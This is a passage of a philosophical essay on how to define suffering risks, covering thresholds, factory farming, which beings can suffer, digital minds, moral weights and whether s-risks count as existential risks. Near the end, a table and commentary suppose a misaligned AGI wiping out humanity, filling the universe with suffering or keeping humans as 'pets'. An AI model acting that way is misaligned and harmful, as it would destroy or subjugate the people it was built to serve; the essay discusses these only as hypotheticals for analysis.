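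Rozas considers two other options. The first is to use average well-being, so that a few minutes of discomfort in an excellent life hardly matter. But in terrible worlds, the average can improve as more people suffer. If a million people suffer at an intensity of 10 and another million join them at an intensity of 8, the average intensity falls to 9, although twice as many people are now in agony. The second is to count lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but this has the earlier problem with excellent lives that each contain a day of agony. Rozas grants that all these options have unpalatable implications and claims only that the total view isn't obviously the least bad. For the narrower purpose of defining s-risks, keeping the total and requiring severity seems the best option, because it gives the expected answer in both the wonderful world and the terrible one.

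An infinite universe would cause a different problem. If unhappy life occurs throughout it at some average density, total suffering is infinite. The total then exceeds B whatever anyone does, and would still be infinite if a catastrophe of 100B were prevented. A relative test that covered the whole universe would also fail, since any finite amount is a zero share of an infinite one. Counting only the region that people from Earth could reach would probably make the amounts finite. A simpler solution is to let S stand for the suffering that a particular event would add, and to compare that amount with B. The suffering added by building a prison for 10^16 minds then has a definite size, whatever happens elsewhere in the universe.

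### Factory farming as the near case

Whether factory farming counts as a suffering risk may depend on how much suffering the definition requires. DiGiovanni reports that about 10 billion land animals were killed for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. If the number rose steadily in between, the total for the half-century was about two trillion. This total excludes fish and includes some animals that did not live on factory farms. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that the rise of factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history.

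Baumann nevertheless excludes it because it does not exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. It cannot, because it is part of current suffering. For the same reason, no past or present practice on Earth can have caused more suffering than the total on Earth so far.

A fairer test might compare factory farming with all other suffering to date. To be ten times as large as the rest, factory farming would have to account for about 91 percent of all suffering so far, and to be a hundred times as large, about 99 percent. Few people who give any weight to the suffering of wild animals over hundreds of millions of years would put its share anywhere near that high. So factory farming fails this test too, and someone who had foreseen its growth in 1960 could not have called it an s-risk.

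Rozas concludes that the definition is too restrictive. This has some merit, because Baumann and Daniel both rely on factory farming to explain their concern. Baumann describes it as structurally similar to an s-risk but smaller in scale, and uses it as a historical precedent to show that indifference combined with new technology can lead to immense suffering. However, a precedent doesn't have to belong to the category it illustrates. Factory farming already has a name and a movement against it, whereas the term "s-risk" was meant to draw attention to futures that few people were thinking about.

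If factory farming continued for another million years at 70 billion animals a year, it would kill 7 × 10^16 animals, about 35,000 times as many as in the half-century to 2020. The resulting suffering might well exceed B for someone who counts only humans and farmed animals. But if "current suffering" in Baumann's typology means a rate, this future would still fail the typology's test, because the rate would never have gone up.

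### Doing without a threshold

Rozas would lower the threshold to include any future that might contain "substantial amounts of suffering". In a footnote, he suggests instead including scenarios that are highly disvaluable in expectation, which would suit people who think that things other than suffering are also bad. Both versions would include the growth of factory farming. But "substantial" is no more precise than "astronomical", and it would also include next year's wars and famines, so the term "suffering risk" would cover most of what charities already work on.

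A more thorough solution is to stop asking whether a scenario qualifies and compare expected suffering directly. Baumann's 2017 account allows this, because it says that a risk's scope multiplied by its probability is a good measure of its seriousness. Rozas reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 0.001. If "several orders of magnitude" means a factor of 1,000, a catastrophe of the minimum size and probability has an expected suffering of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 times current suffering over an equal period. With any higher probability or larger scope, its expected suffering would exceed current suffering, whether or not factory farming counts as an s-risk.

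The same method shows what DiGiovanni's argument for concentrating on the worst outcomes requires. Suppose the future will be either typical, with suffering M, or terrible, with a larger amount W, and that the terrible future has probability p. Removing all suffering from the typical future would prevent (1 − p)M in expectation, and turning the terrible future into a typical one would prevent p(W − M). The second figure is larger whenever W is greater than M/p. If the terrible future has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it must therefore contain more than a thousand times as much suffering as the typical one. DiGiovanni thinks the gap may be very large, since there is no sign so far of civilisations filling space with sentient minds, and the future could become far worse than business as usual. He adds that later generations may get rid of familiar kinds of suffering without our help. These claims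 concern M, W and p, and don't involve B or t.

Actual decisions also depend on how much difference people can make. If a campaign would reduce the suffering on factory farms by 1 percent, and the same money spent on research would lower the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, the research prevents more suffering in expectation only if the catastrophe would involve more than 10,000 times as much suffering as factory farming. A scenario could easily pass both thresholds and still be the less effective use of the money.

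Direct comparison has two serious drawbacks. It relies on estimates of p, which are little better than guesses for most of these scenarios, whereas the absolute test requires only a rough idea of S. It also leads to what Rozas calls the problem of fanaticism, in which a scenario becomes the top priority if it is bad enough, however improbable it is. Rozas says that Baumann endorses this, which seems a little unfair. In the 2017 introduction, Baumann acknowledges that many people would find it counterintuitive to focus on risks of negligible probability just because the stakes are astronomical, but he replies that the probability of s-risks is not negligible. His argument therefore doesn't depend on accepting fanaticism, though his formula allows it. Rozas knows of no good alternative to expected value that avoids the problem, and suggests that people who reject fanaticism work on s-risks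 that are less severe but more likely, which requires a looser definition than Baumann's, or none at all.

The absolute threshold is still useful as a first filter. A researcher with fifty scenarios and no reliable probabilities can at least set aside those that would fall below it even if they happened. Factory farming would be filtered out, but it should be included in any later comparison of expected suffering, because its probability is 1.

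## Whose suffering counts

None of the definitions states whose suffering matters. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor write of "beings", "minds" and "subroutines" without naming a species or a material that a mind has to be made of. Daniel's definition mentions only suffering. Anyone who applies these definitions therefore has to decide which beings can suffer and how much each one's suffering counts.

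Those views affect both sides of the usual comparison of future suffering with Earth's past suffering. Someone who decides that fish can suffer will count more potential victims in the future, but also far more past suffering that a future catastrophe would have to exceed.

### Suffering so far, for humans and for other animals

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion humans have been born. Years of life are a better measure of suffering than births, because life expectancy was probably only about 10 years for most of human history. The Bureau assumes 80 births a year for every 1,000 people before 1 CE, which works out to 12.5 years of life per birth. The same calculation for every period in the Bureau's table gives a total of about two trillion years. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *The Case for Longtermism*, imagines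 one person living every human life in turn, and puts the total at roughly four trillion years. The calculations below use his figure, though using the lower one would change nothing important.

Fish outnumber all other vertebrates. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that there are about 10^15 fish, rounded to the nearest power of ten, about 10^20 marine arthropods (mostly small crustaceans) and about 10^21 nematodes (mostly microscopic roundworms). Suppose these numbers have stayed the same for 500 million years, roughly as long as vertebrates have existed, and that every being spends a tenth of its life suffering. The tenth is a placeholder, and whether the lives of wild animals are much worse than that is a separate dispute.

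| Who counts | Alive now | Years lived so far | Years of suffering so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^11 |
| All vertebrates | 10^15 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Vertebrates and arthropods | 10^20 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Vertebrates, arthropods and nematodes | 10^21 | 5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^28 |

The animal figures could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. *How many wild animals are there?*, a page on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^15 for fish and a rough figure of 10^18 for copepods, the tiny crustaceans that make up most of the animal plankton. It also links to a critic who thinks its figures for mammals and birds are too high, because biologists tend to study places where animals are plentiful. But a hundredfold error is small next to the gap between the first two rows, which is more than a hundred billionfold. Deciding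 whether fish suffering counts therefore matters far more than estimating the number of fish accurately.

### What a wider count does to a scenario

Suppose a scenario must involve ten times as much suffering as Earth's past to "vastly exceed" it. Ten times a tenth is one, so the threshold equals the number of years lived so far.

A regime that held a trillion people in forced labour for a thousand years, and made them suffer the whole time, would cause 10^15 years of suffering. If only humans count, that is 250 times the amount needed for an s-risk, so the regime clearly qualifies. If all vertebrates count, it falls short by a factor of 500 million. Nobody disputes that the victims suffer, and they suffer equally in both cases. The classification changes only because counting other vertebrates, including fish, raises the threshold.

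DiGiovanni describes a future in which agents from Earth spread wildlife to other planets, and each planet on average repeats the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history. A thousand such planets would contain a thousand times Earth's past suffering, whether we count only vertebrates or include nematodes too, because counting more animals raises the past and future totals in proportion. If only humans count, the scenario has no victims.

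It seems perverse that learning something about fish could mean that enslaving a trillion people no longer counts as an s-risk. One reply is that this is how a comparison works. Someone who believed that a year of a fish's suffering was as bad as a year of a prisoner's would think that suffering in the oceans had already been much worse than suffering under the regime. The reply is consistent, but hardly anyone believes that the two years are equally bad. The table weights all animals equally, so much of the problem may come from the equal weights and not from including fish. The relative threshold has the same weakness, because a wider count also increases expected future suffering.

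### Insects, mites and worms

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers issued in April 2024, finds strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. It finds "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs. One piece of evidence it cites is that bumblebees appear to play. It concludes that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility when making decisions that affect these animals.

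Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who helped organise the declaration, develops a similar standard in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience and is good enough to guide precautions. He counts insects as candidates without trying to prove that they feel anything, and he wants panels of citizens to help decide which precautions would be proportionate. This approach is sensible for writing a law on crab slaughter but less useful for measuring s-risks, because a list of candidates does not include estimates of how much each one suffers.

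The total also depends on which arthropods are included. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that soils contain about 10^19 arthropods, to within a factor of two. More than 95 percent are mites and springtails, tiny soil animals that biologists no longer classify as insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10^17 insects in the soil, and species that live above ground add little to the number. Over 500 million years, this comes to 2.5 × 10^26 years of life, about one two-hundredth of the figure for all arthropods. Decapods would add more, but the published totals do not separate them from other marine arthropods.

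So the highest baselines depend on copepods, mites and nematodes, none of which the declaration names. Its list of invertebrates is preceded by "at minimum", so it does not rule these animals out, but the evidence for consciousness is weakest in the most numerous animals. The best-studied nematode has only 302 neurons, and even Tomasik, who shakes out his bed sheet every day out of concern for dust mites, thinks nematodes matter less than insects.

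Even simpler organisms make the problem worse. According to Reducing Suffering, there may be 10^23 to 10^25 protozoa and about 5 × 10^30 bacteria. Tomasik would give protozoa "very small amounts of ethical significance". Even if a bacterium counted for one ten-billionth as much as a copepod, bacteria would still outweigh all the arthropods on Earth. Anyone who gives some weight to everything has to give the simplest things extraordinarily little, or microbes will account for most of the suffering in history.

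### Digital minds

Counting digital minds, unlike counting mites, leaves past suffering almost unchanged, because few if any sentient programs have existed so far. But it adds a vast number of potential victims. Whether digital minds can suffer is therefore especially important under the absolute threshold.

The usual argument that a computer program could be sentient relies on a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before, and there is no obvious point at which their experience would stop. Opponents reply that a chip could reproduce a neuron's signals without reproducing whatever in living tissue gives rise to feeling, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The lack of an obvious stopping point does not show that the experience would continue.

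In a 2021 paper on artificial suffering, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He proposed four necessary conditions for suffering: the system must be conscious, have a model of itself as a subject, have some states that feel bad, and be unable to recognise the self-model as a model, so that it cannot distance itself from those states. Engineers have no accepted theory for determining when a system meets these conditions, and software is easy to copy. Metzinger argued that this uncertainty is a reason to stop. His argument assumes only that there is a serious chance machine consciousness is possible and that mistakes could multiply quickly, though someone who thinks machine consciousness is impossible will find the ban pointless.

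In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and many colleagues set out a method for reducing the uncertainty. They take scientific theories of consciousness, work out what kind of information processing each one requires, and check whether an AI system has it. Birch stresses that a language model trained on human writing can produce convincing complaints of pain whether or not it feels any, and the method avoids this problem by examining how the system works rather than its output. The method assumes that the right kind of processing could be enough for consciousness, so it cannot persuade people who think living tissue is essential.

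In January 2026, the research group Rethink Priorities published a model that combines many theories of consciousness and expresses the result as a probability. Its initial results count against consciousness in 2024 language models, though not decisively. Both projects mainly address consciousness, but a conscious program might never have a bad experience, so estimating suffering would also require evidence about Metzinger's third condition. Baumann offers a speculative reason to expect bad experiences in some advanced systems. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that negative reward signals may make learning more efficient, and he thinks we might consider a sufficiently complex system that learns from such signals capable of suffering.

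It is also unclear how to count digital victims. An AI system that contains a thousand suffering subroutines could count as one victim or a thousand.

### Suffering that nobody feels

Steven Umbrello and Stefan Sorgner would widen the range of possible sufferers further. In *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering* (2019), they borrow the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's idea of nonconscious cognition, in which a system interprets information and responds to it without being aware of doing so. They argue that at least one type of suffering can be based on such cognition, and that AI systems with bodies might undergo it.

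One objection is that suffering requires experience. Even under a general anaesthetic, a surgical patient's body responds to the scalpel with a surge of stress hormones, and the nervous system still processes information about damage. We give the anaesthetic to prevent the experience, and we consider it a success even though the hormones still rise. If the hormonal reaction were suffering, anaesthesia would be much less successful than we think.

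Umbrello and Sorgner could answer that people have often been too confident about which processes are unconscious. That is a fair warning, but we can allow for the chance that a process is conscious without adding a second kind of suffering. Using their concept to define s-risks would also greatly raise the baseline amount of suffering, since every animal's body constantly regulates itself unconsciously. It seems better to keep defining suffering as experience that feels bad.

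### Three ways to handle the uncertainty

The following scenario can be assessed in several ways. 10^16 uploaded human minds are imprisoned around each of a thousand stars and suffer for a million years, for a total of 10^25 years of suffering. The example assumes that vertebrates can certainly suffer and that digital minds and arthropods each have a 10 percent chance of being able to. These probabilities are invented, and nematodes are left out to keep the sums short.

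The simplest way to decide whose suffering counts is to count beings in full if their probability of sentience is above a cut-off, and otherwise not at all. A second method multiplies each being's suffering by the probability that it is sentient. A third gives each species a moral weight for how much its suffering matters compared with a human's, assuming that it is sentient.

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests basing such weights on the square root of brain size. This is a compromise, because he thinks that counting individuals gives tiny animals too much importance and that counting total brain mass gives them too little. Figures from Bar-On and colleagues imply that an average marine arthropod has about one 600-millionth of a human's body mass. If we use body mass as a rough stand-in for brain mass, the arthropod gets a weight of about 0.00004, the square root of that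 fraction, and an average fish gets about 0.01. The uploads copy human brains, so they get 1.

| Method | Suffering in the scenario | Amount to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50 percent | 0 | 5 × 10^23 | fails, because it has no victims |
| Cut-off at 5 percent | 10^25 | 5 × 10^28 | fails by a factor of 5,000 |
| Probability of sentience | 10^24 | 5 × 10^27 | fails by a factor of 5,000 |
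| Moral weights | 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | passes by a factor of 5 |

A cut-off is easy to apply but discards information. Under the 50 percent rule, the prisoners would count for nothing at 49 percent and fully at 51. Moving the cut-off also has an odd effect. The scenario fails the strict rule because that rule excludes the uploads, and it fails the lenient rule because that rule includes the copepods.

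Weighting by probability removes the sudden jumps, but the average can mislead. The threshold is 5 × 10^23 if arthropods cannot suffer and 5 × 10^28 if they can, so the averaged figure of 5 × 10^27 is wrong either way. We can instead estimate the probability that the scenario is an s-risk. It is one only if digital minds can suffer and arthropods cannot, in which case it exceeds the threshold by a factor of 20. If the two questions are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. This is more informative than saying the scenario "fails by a factor of 5,000", and a 9 percent chance of that much suffering would worry most people. The two questions may not be independent, though, because a theory on which very simple processing is enough for sentience would make sentience more likely in both groups.

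Moral weights are the most promising of the three because they directly address the oddity of treating a copepod like a person. They can also be combined with probabilities. In this example the result hardly changes, because the tenfold discount applies to the uploads and to nearly all of the baseline. But no experiment can confirm a moral weight, and other plausible rules give very different answers. *How many neurons are there?*, a post on Eukaryote Writes Blog, roughly estimates the total for the whole history of life at 10^32 to 10^33 neuron-years (the number of neurons multiplied by the years they existed). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If suffering is proportional to neurons, including simulated ones, the prison scenario passes, with almost 10^36 neuron-years, or roughly 900 to 9,000 times the historical total.

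When moral weights are uncertain, their average also depends on which species we use as the unit. Suppose we think a fish's suffering is equally likely to count for a hundredth as much as a human's or for just as much. On average, a fish is then worth about 0.5 humans. But we could equally say that a human is worth either 100 fish or one, which averages 50.5 and makes a fish worth about 0.02 humans. The same beliefs give answers that differ by a factor of about 25. Anyone who publishes weighted totals should say which unit they chose. Because the results vary so much, it would also help to give the total under two or three rules.

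### Sorting s-risks by victim

Baumann divides s-risks into those that affect humans, those that affect nonhuman animals and those that affect artificial minds. He says his examples mainly concern animals and artificial minds because other people are more likely to neglect those risks, though s-risks to humans are not unimportant. The Center on Long-Term Risk article supports him with the psychological point that "unusual or small minds" are less likely to evoke empathy.

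Neglect is a good reason for a researcher to choose a topic, because the easiest improvements are probably still available, but it doesn't show that animals or artificial minds would make up most of the victims. DiGiovanni reports a more direct argument that digital minds may be cheaper to create and more productive than biological ones, in which case most minds in the long-term future could be digital. The argument includes the caveat that their makers could design them to be happy, so a large digital population need not mean much digital suffering.

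Baumann's description of his own examples also fits some better than others. Factory farming, wildlife on other planets and simulated minds all involve nonhuman victims. His examples of deliberate cruelty, such as religious persecution, excessive criminal punishment and war, are things people have done to one another. Examples with human victims also make it easier to argue convincingly, since no one doubts that humans can suffer.

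Uploads such as Greta are hard to classify because they could belong with the humans or with the artificial minds. Similarly, the creatures in a detailed simulation of evolution could belong with the animals or with the artificial minds. It seems best to put both among the artificial minds, because the main doubt about whether they suffer is whether any computer program can suffer.

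## Whether suffering risks are a kind of existential risk

Whichever victims we count, a future with astronomical numbers of them sounds like the ruin of humanity's prospects, and several writers treat every s-risk as an existential risk. Their argument has two premises:

1. Any event that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life is an existential catastrophe.
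2. Any event that brings about suffering on an astronomical scale would permanently and drastically curtail that potential.

If both premises are true, every s-risk is an existential risk. The first comes directly from Bostrom's 2002 definition, so the dispute is about the second. The LessWrong entry states the second in one sentence, using some of Bostrom's wording, and gives no further argument for it.

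Daniel also concludes that s-risks are existential risks, using Bostrom's grid of scope and severity. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he places s-risks beyond extinction on both axes, where outcomes add things we would want to avoid as well as removing everything valuable. Existential risks are those with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity, so s-risks meet both conditions.

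The argument may hold without Daniel's additions to the grid. In the 2002 version, Bostrom gave a lifetime prison sentence as an example of a "terminal" outcome for one person, because it radically reduces that person's potential to live as they want. If all future people spent their lives in confinement like Greta's, that would be an existential catastrophe even on that version.

But the grid measures severity by how badly an outcome affects the whole population at risk, and Daniel's definition of an s-risk doesn't require the suffering to reach everyone. A future could contain far more severe suffering than has ever existed on Earth and still include nearly everything that anyone hoped for. The grid therefore shows only that the s-risks in its far corner are existential risks.

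### Futures with more happiness than suffering

Althaus and Gloor deny that there is an existential risk in their example of an event with 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. If an unhappy life is as bad as a happy one is good, the event lowers the value of the future by one part in ten billion. They concede that it might be an existential risk in a "rather weak sense", because the future would have been better if the unhappy beings had been happy. Compared with that better future, the loss is two parts in ten billion.

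This is a loss of potential, but hardly a drastic one. A civilisation that lasts ten billion years loses about as much if it starts a year late, and Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. If any loss of potential were enough to make the 10^25 unhappy beings an existential catastrophe, the one-year delay would be one too.

The result changes if suffering counts for much more than happiness. The event would destroy half the value of the future for someone who thinks it takes five billion happy lives to make up for one unhappy life. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would consider the whole future ruined, provided the unhappy beings suffer badly enough. On the most extreme view, happiness has no positive value at all, so the best possible future is one without suffering, and it is no better than an empty universe.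 People who hold this view have strong reason to fear the event, but it is hard to say what potential it would curtail.

Daniel's universe, one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, is a closer case. Suppose a universe completely full of happiness would be worth 200 units. If happiness and suffering count equally, Daniel's universe is worth 150 − 50 = 100 units, or half the maximum. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the universe is worth 0, and if five times as much, it is worth −100.

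Daniel concedes that some s-risks may not be existential risks, if humanity's full potential could include suffering on an astronomical scale. He thinks that calling the universe he describes humanity's full potential requires the view that its happiness or other goods outweigh its suffering. He is right, but this isn't enough. If happiness and suffering are weighted equally, the happiness in this universe outweighs the suffering, but half the possible value is missing. The universe would be humanity's full potential only if the happiness could not have existed without the suffering.

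So the reply that potential is still lost is much stronger here than in the case of the 10^25 unhappy beings. Whether losing half is "drastic" depends partly on wording. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom calls a future a "flawed realization" if humanity develops mature technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means the future realises only a small part of the value it could have had. Half isn't a small part, so Daniel's universe doesn't qualify at equal weights, but it clearly does if suffering counts three times as much.

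The same paper contains a different way to defend the second premise. Bostrom argues that we should treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. If we know exactly what will happen but reasonably think it might be existentially bad, we can call it an existential risk, even if it turns out not to be bad at all. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that happiness and suffering count equally and 20 percent confident that suffering counts five times as much. For that person, Daniel's universe has a 20 percent chance of being worse than nothing, and a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe is an existential risk.

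This approach makes s-risks existential risks, but it does the same for almost any ambitious future that a credible moral view would condemn. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants, and says that even if everyone agreed on which future to choose, there would still be an existential risk of choosing badly.

### Suffering that ends, and suffering elsewhere

The second premise also requires the loss to be permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life after 2200 goes on as it would have otherwise. This is a very clear s-risk, but humanity's potential is intact from 2200 onwards.

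Greaves calls the example unrealistic and says the cases people worry about don't include short bursts of suffering like this one. However, suffering can be brief on a cosmic scale and still last a very long time. The prison camps around a thousand stars, described earlier, produce 10^25 years of suffering over a million years, about 25 trillion times the earlier estimate for all human beings so far. Suppose the camps then close, the prisoners go free, and civilisation flourishes for as long as the universe allows. Bostrom estimates that biological human beings could live at least 10^34 years in total in the part of the universe we can reach. If a year of suffering cancels out a year of good life, the camps cancel out about a billionth of that total.

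The example shows how easily a catastrophe can be an s-risk without being an existential risk. The usual test for an s-risk compares its suffering with the suffering in Earth's past, while the test for an existential risk compares a loss with everything the future could contain. If Bostrom's estimate is even roughly right, the second amount is enormously larger than the first, and any catastrophe whose size is between them is an s-risk but not an existential risk. The two categories still differ under Gloor's relative threshold, because a catastrophe can make up most of expected future suffering and still take away very little of the future's value.

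Bostrom's definition also concerns only Earth-originating intelligent life. If an alien civilisation tortured trillions of its own members in a region that nobody from Earth could ever reach, this would be one of Baumann's non-influenceable s-risks, but it would not affect humanity's potential.

The answer is different if humanity could help. In a note, Bostrom suggests that we may have responsibilities to suffering animals in nature, possibly including extraterrestrial ones, and that a technologically mature humanity that failed to help them could be a flawed realization. Whether this failure amounted to an existential catastrophe would depend on how much of humanity's possible value came from helping them. If that share were small, humanity could leave a planet full of animals to suffer and still realize most of its potential.

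If an AI kills everyone and then creates vast numbers of suffering minds, an existential catastrophe has certainly happened. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as one, including those that some theories of value would judge fairly benign. But this outcome may not be an extinction in his sense, because he uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A capable enough AI would meet that description. If the AI is humanity's successor, the outcome is a flawed realization, which is also an existential catastrophe.

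Suppose that a pandemic kills everyone, and a million years later aliens settle the empty solar system and fill it with suffering minds. The pandemic is the existential catastrophe. The aliens' arrival is a separate event, and by then humanity has no potential left to lose. Whether an s-risk is an existential risk therefore depends on whether we are asking about the event that causes the suffering or the whole course of history that contains it.

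### Other definitions of existential catastrophe

All these verdicts rely on Bostrom's definitions, which other writers have replaced or refined. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) first consider the simplest alternative, which counts only the end of our descendants' existence as an existential catastrophe. They reject it using the example of a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape and that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption was bad, but most of the damage came earlier, when the regime took over. If the regime had run camps like those in the previous example, the definition would look even worse, because it would count as the catastrophe the eruption that ended the prisoners' suffering by killing them, and not the camps.

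*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and describes this loss as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One kind is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Universal, permanent misery qualifies. If happiness and suffering count equally, Daniel's universe has half the value of the best one, so it does not qualify. The camps that eventually close don't qualify either, because they don't lock civilisation into a bad set of futures.

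Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose a more flexible definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They argue that potential is a matter of degree. If a regime took power and left humanity a slight chance of escape, that would be an outcome we should try hard to avoid, yet the loss wouldn't be permanent if humanity did escape. Under their definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value. If the chance of escape later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, and that is a second catastrophe.

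The fraction of expected value lost can be greater than one. Suppose humanity has an even chance of either filling the universe with happiness, worth 200 units, or dying out painlessly, worth zero. The expected value of the future is 0.5 × 200 = 100 units. An event that makes extinction certain reduces this to zero, a loss of 100 percent. An event that makes it certain that an AI will fill the universe with suffering, worth −200 units, causes a loss of 300 units, or 300 percent. Both events are existential catastrophes under the definition, although the second is three times as bad as the first.

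On the same figures, if suffering and happiness count equally, Daniel's universe is worth 100 units. That is exactly what people expected beforehand, so an event that guaranteed it would cause no loss of expected value. If humanity's chance of a universe full of happiness had been only a quarter, the expected value would have been 50 units, and the event would have doubled it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", building on J. R. R. Tolkien's term for a sudden turn for the better. An event that guaranteed suffering in a quarter of the universe could therefore be one of the best things ever to happen. Many people would accept this strange conclusion if the alternative was probably extinction. It becomes false if suffering counts five times as much as happiness, because the universe is then worth −100 units.

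Greaves repairs some problems with this approach. Cotton-Barratt and Ord write simply of "expected value", so the torture of aliens whom we can never reach would be an existential catastrophe on a literal reading if there were enough of it. Greaves therefore considers only the value of humanity's future, which she measures as the value that would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly died out. This leaves out aliens with whom we have no contact but includes animals or aliens whom humanity would otherwise have rescued. She also makes the loss relative to that benchmark. Her test, apart from a further condition of permanence, is

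V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where V is the expected value before the event, V(C) is the expected value if the event happens, V(X) is the expected value if humanity painlessly dies out at once, and α is a large fraction. She says that one might set α at 90 percent, but 50 percent would also be reasonable.

The permanence condition is meant to exclude cases like the sadist's, but Greaves points out that it can be read in two ways. Judged from the 2020s, the sadist destroys a large part of the value of the future, and that will always remain true. But people in 2200 who look ahead will find nothing missing. The condition excludes the case only if it requires a loss as judged from every later point in time. That reading makes sense if we are interested in humanity's prospects, but it is a poor way to measure suffering, since the torture is no less bad once it is over.

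This table shows the results for the five cases if happiness and suffering count equally and humanity's future has a very high expected value.

| Case | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones | no | no | no | no |
| A universe one quarter full of suffering | no | no | depends on what was likely before | depends on what was likely before |
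| Astronomical torture that ends before 2200 | no | no | yes | no |
| Astronomical torture among aliens out of reach | no | no | yes, read literally | no |
| An AI kills everyone and creates vast suffering | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Potential, and how suffering weighs against happiness

Most of the differences in the table come from how people interpret "potential". Greaves considers three interpretations, two of which she finds in a note in Ord's book.

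Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible, in which case hardly anything reduces it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. As long as that chance remained, the best future would still be possible. She adds that even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together. A regime that tortured trillions of digital minds would also leave the best future possible if it had some chance of being overthrown, so very few s-risks would be existential risks.

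Potential might instead mean how well the future would go if humanity did the best it could. This seems to be what people mean when they say that someone wasted their potential. But this definition gives the wrong result for s-risks that continue because of bad choices. If people could free the digital minds at any time but never do, the future would still go just as well if they acted well, so by this definition humanity's potential has not been reduced.

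Greaves prefers to define potential as expected value. Any s-risk that greatly worsens our prospects is then an existential risk, even if there is some hope of recovery. I think this is the most useful of the three definitions for comparing s-risks with extinction, because it measures both by their effect on expected value.

Expected value depends on what people know, which causes a problem when suffering is hidden. Suppose engineers build a trillion of Daniel's "voiceless" minds, which suffer but can't report it, and the world finds out ten years later. Everyone's estimate of the future's value drops on the day of the discovery, even though the discovery isn't the catastrophe and, if anything, gives people a chance to stop. Greaves discusses a similar case, in which a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow. She proposes asking what an event would bring about, not what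 we would infer from learning that it had happened. By that test, the catastrophe is building the minds, because learning about the suffering doesn't cause it.

Every reading of potential leaves open how to weigh suffering against happiness, and Greaves's test gives the wrong results for people who weigh suffering heavily enough. Suppose someone expects the future to be worth −10 units, because its suffering outweighs its happiness, and values painless extinction at zero. With α at 50 percent, the right-hand side of the test is 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. For a lasting improvement from −10 to −6 units, the left-hand side is −10 − (−6) = −4. Since −4 is greater than −5, the improvement would count as an existential catastrophe. Painless extinction would not, because its left-hand side is −10, which is less than −5.

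Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She says that people who reject this view of extinction will need a different benchmark, but she doesn't specify one. This gap is awkward for the study of s-risks because many of the people who work on them hold suffering-focused views. Some of them may still expect the future to be good on balance, and the test works normally for them.

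### The four-way table

The LessWrong entry divides existential risks by whether they involve human extinction and whether they involve immense suffering. All four of its examples begin with a misaligned AGI, an artificial general intelligence whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

| | Extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Immense suffering** | The AGI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AGI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
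| **No immense suffering** | The AGI wipes out humans | The AGI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing immense suffering |

Daniel mentions a possible reason for creating the simulated aliens. An AI that cared only about making paperclips might run simulations to estimate how likely it was to meet aliens who would interfere with production. The example in the top right-hand cell is less clear, because it doesn't specify who has the experiences. If the AGI used all available matter for them, there might be no room left for human beings, in which case the example would belong in the other column.

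The table shows that extinction and suffering are separate questions. If an AI wiped out humanity, the universe could afterwards be empty or full of misery. The pets show that an existential catastrophe needn't involve either extinction or suffering. Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that it never uses, would go in the same cell. Those people suffer, but there are too few of them for an s-risk.

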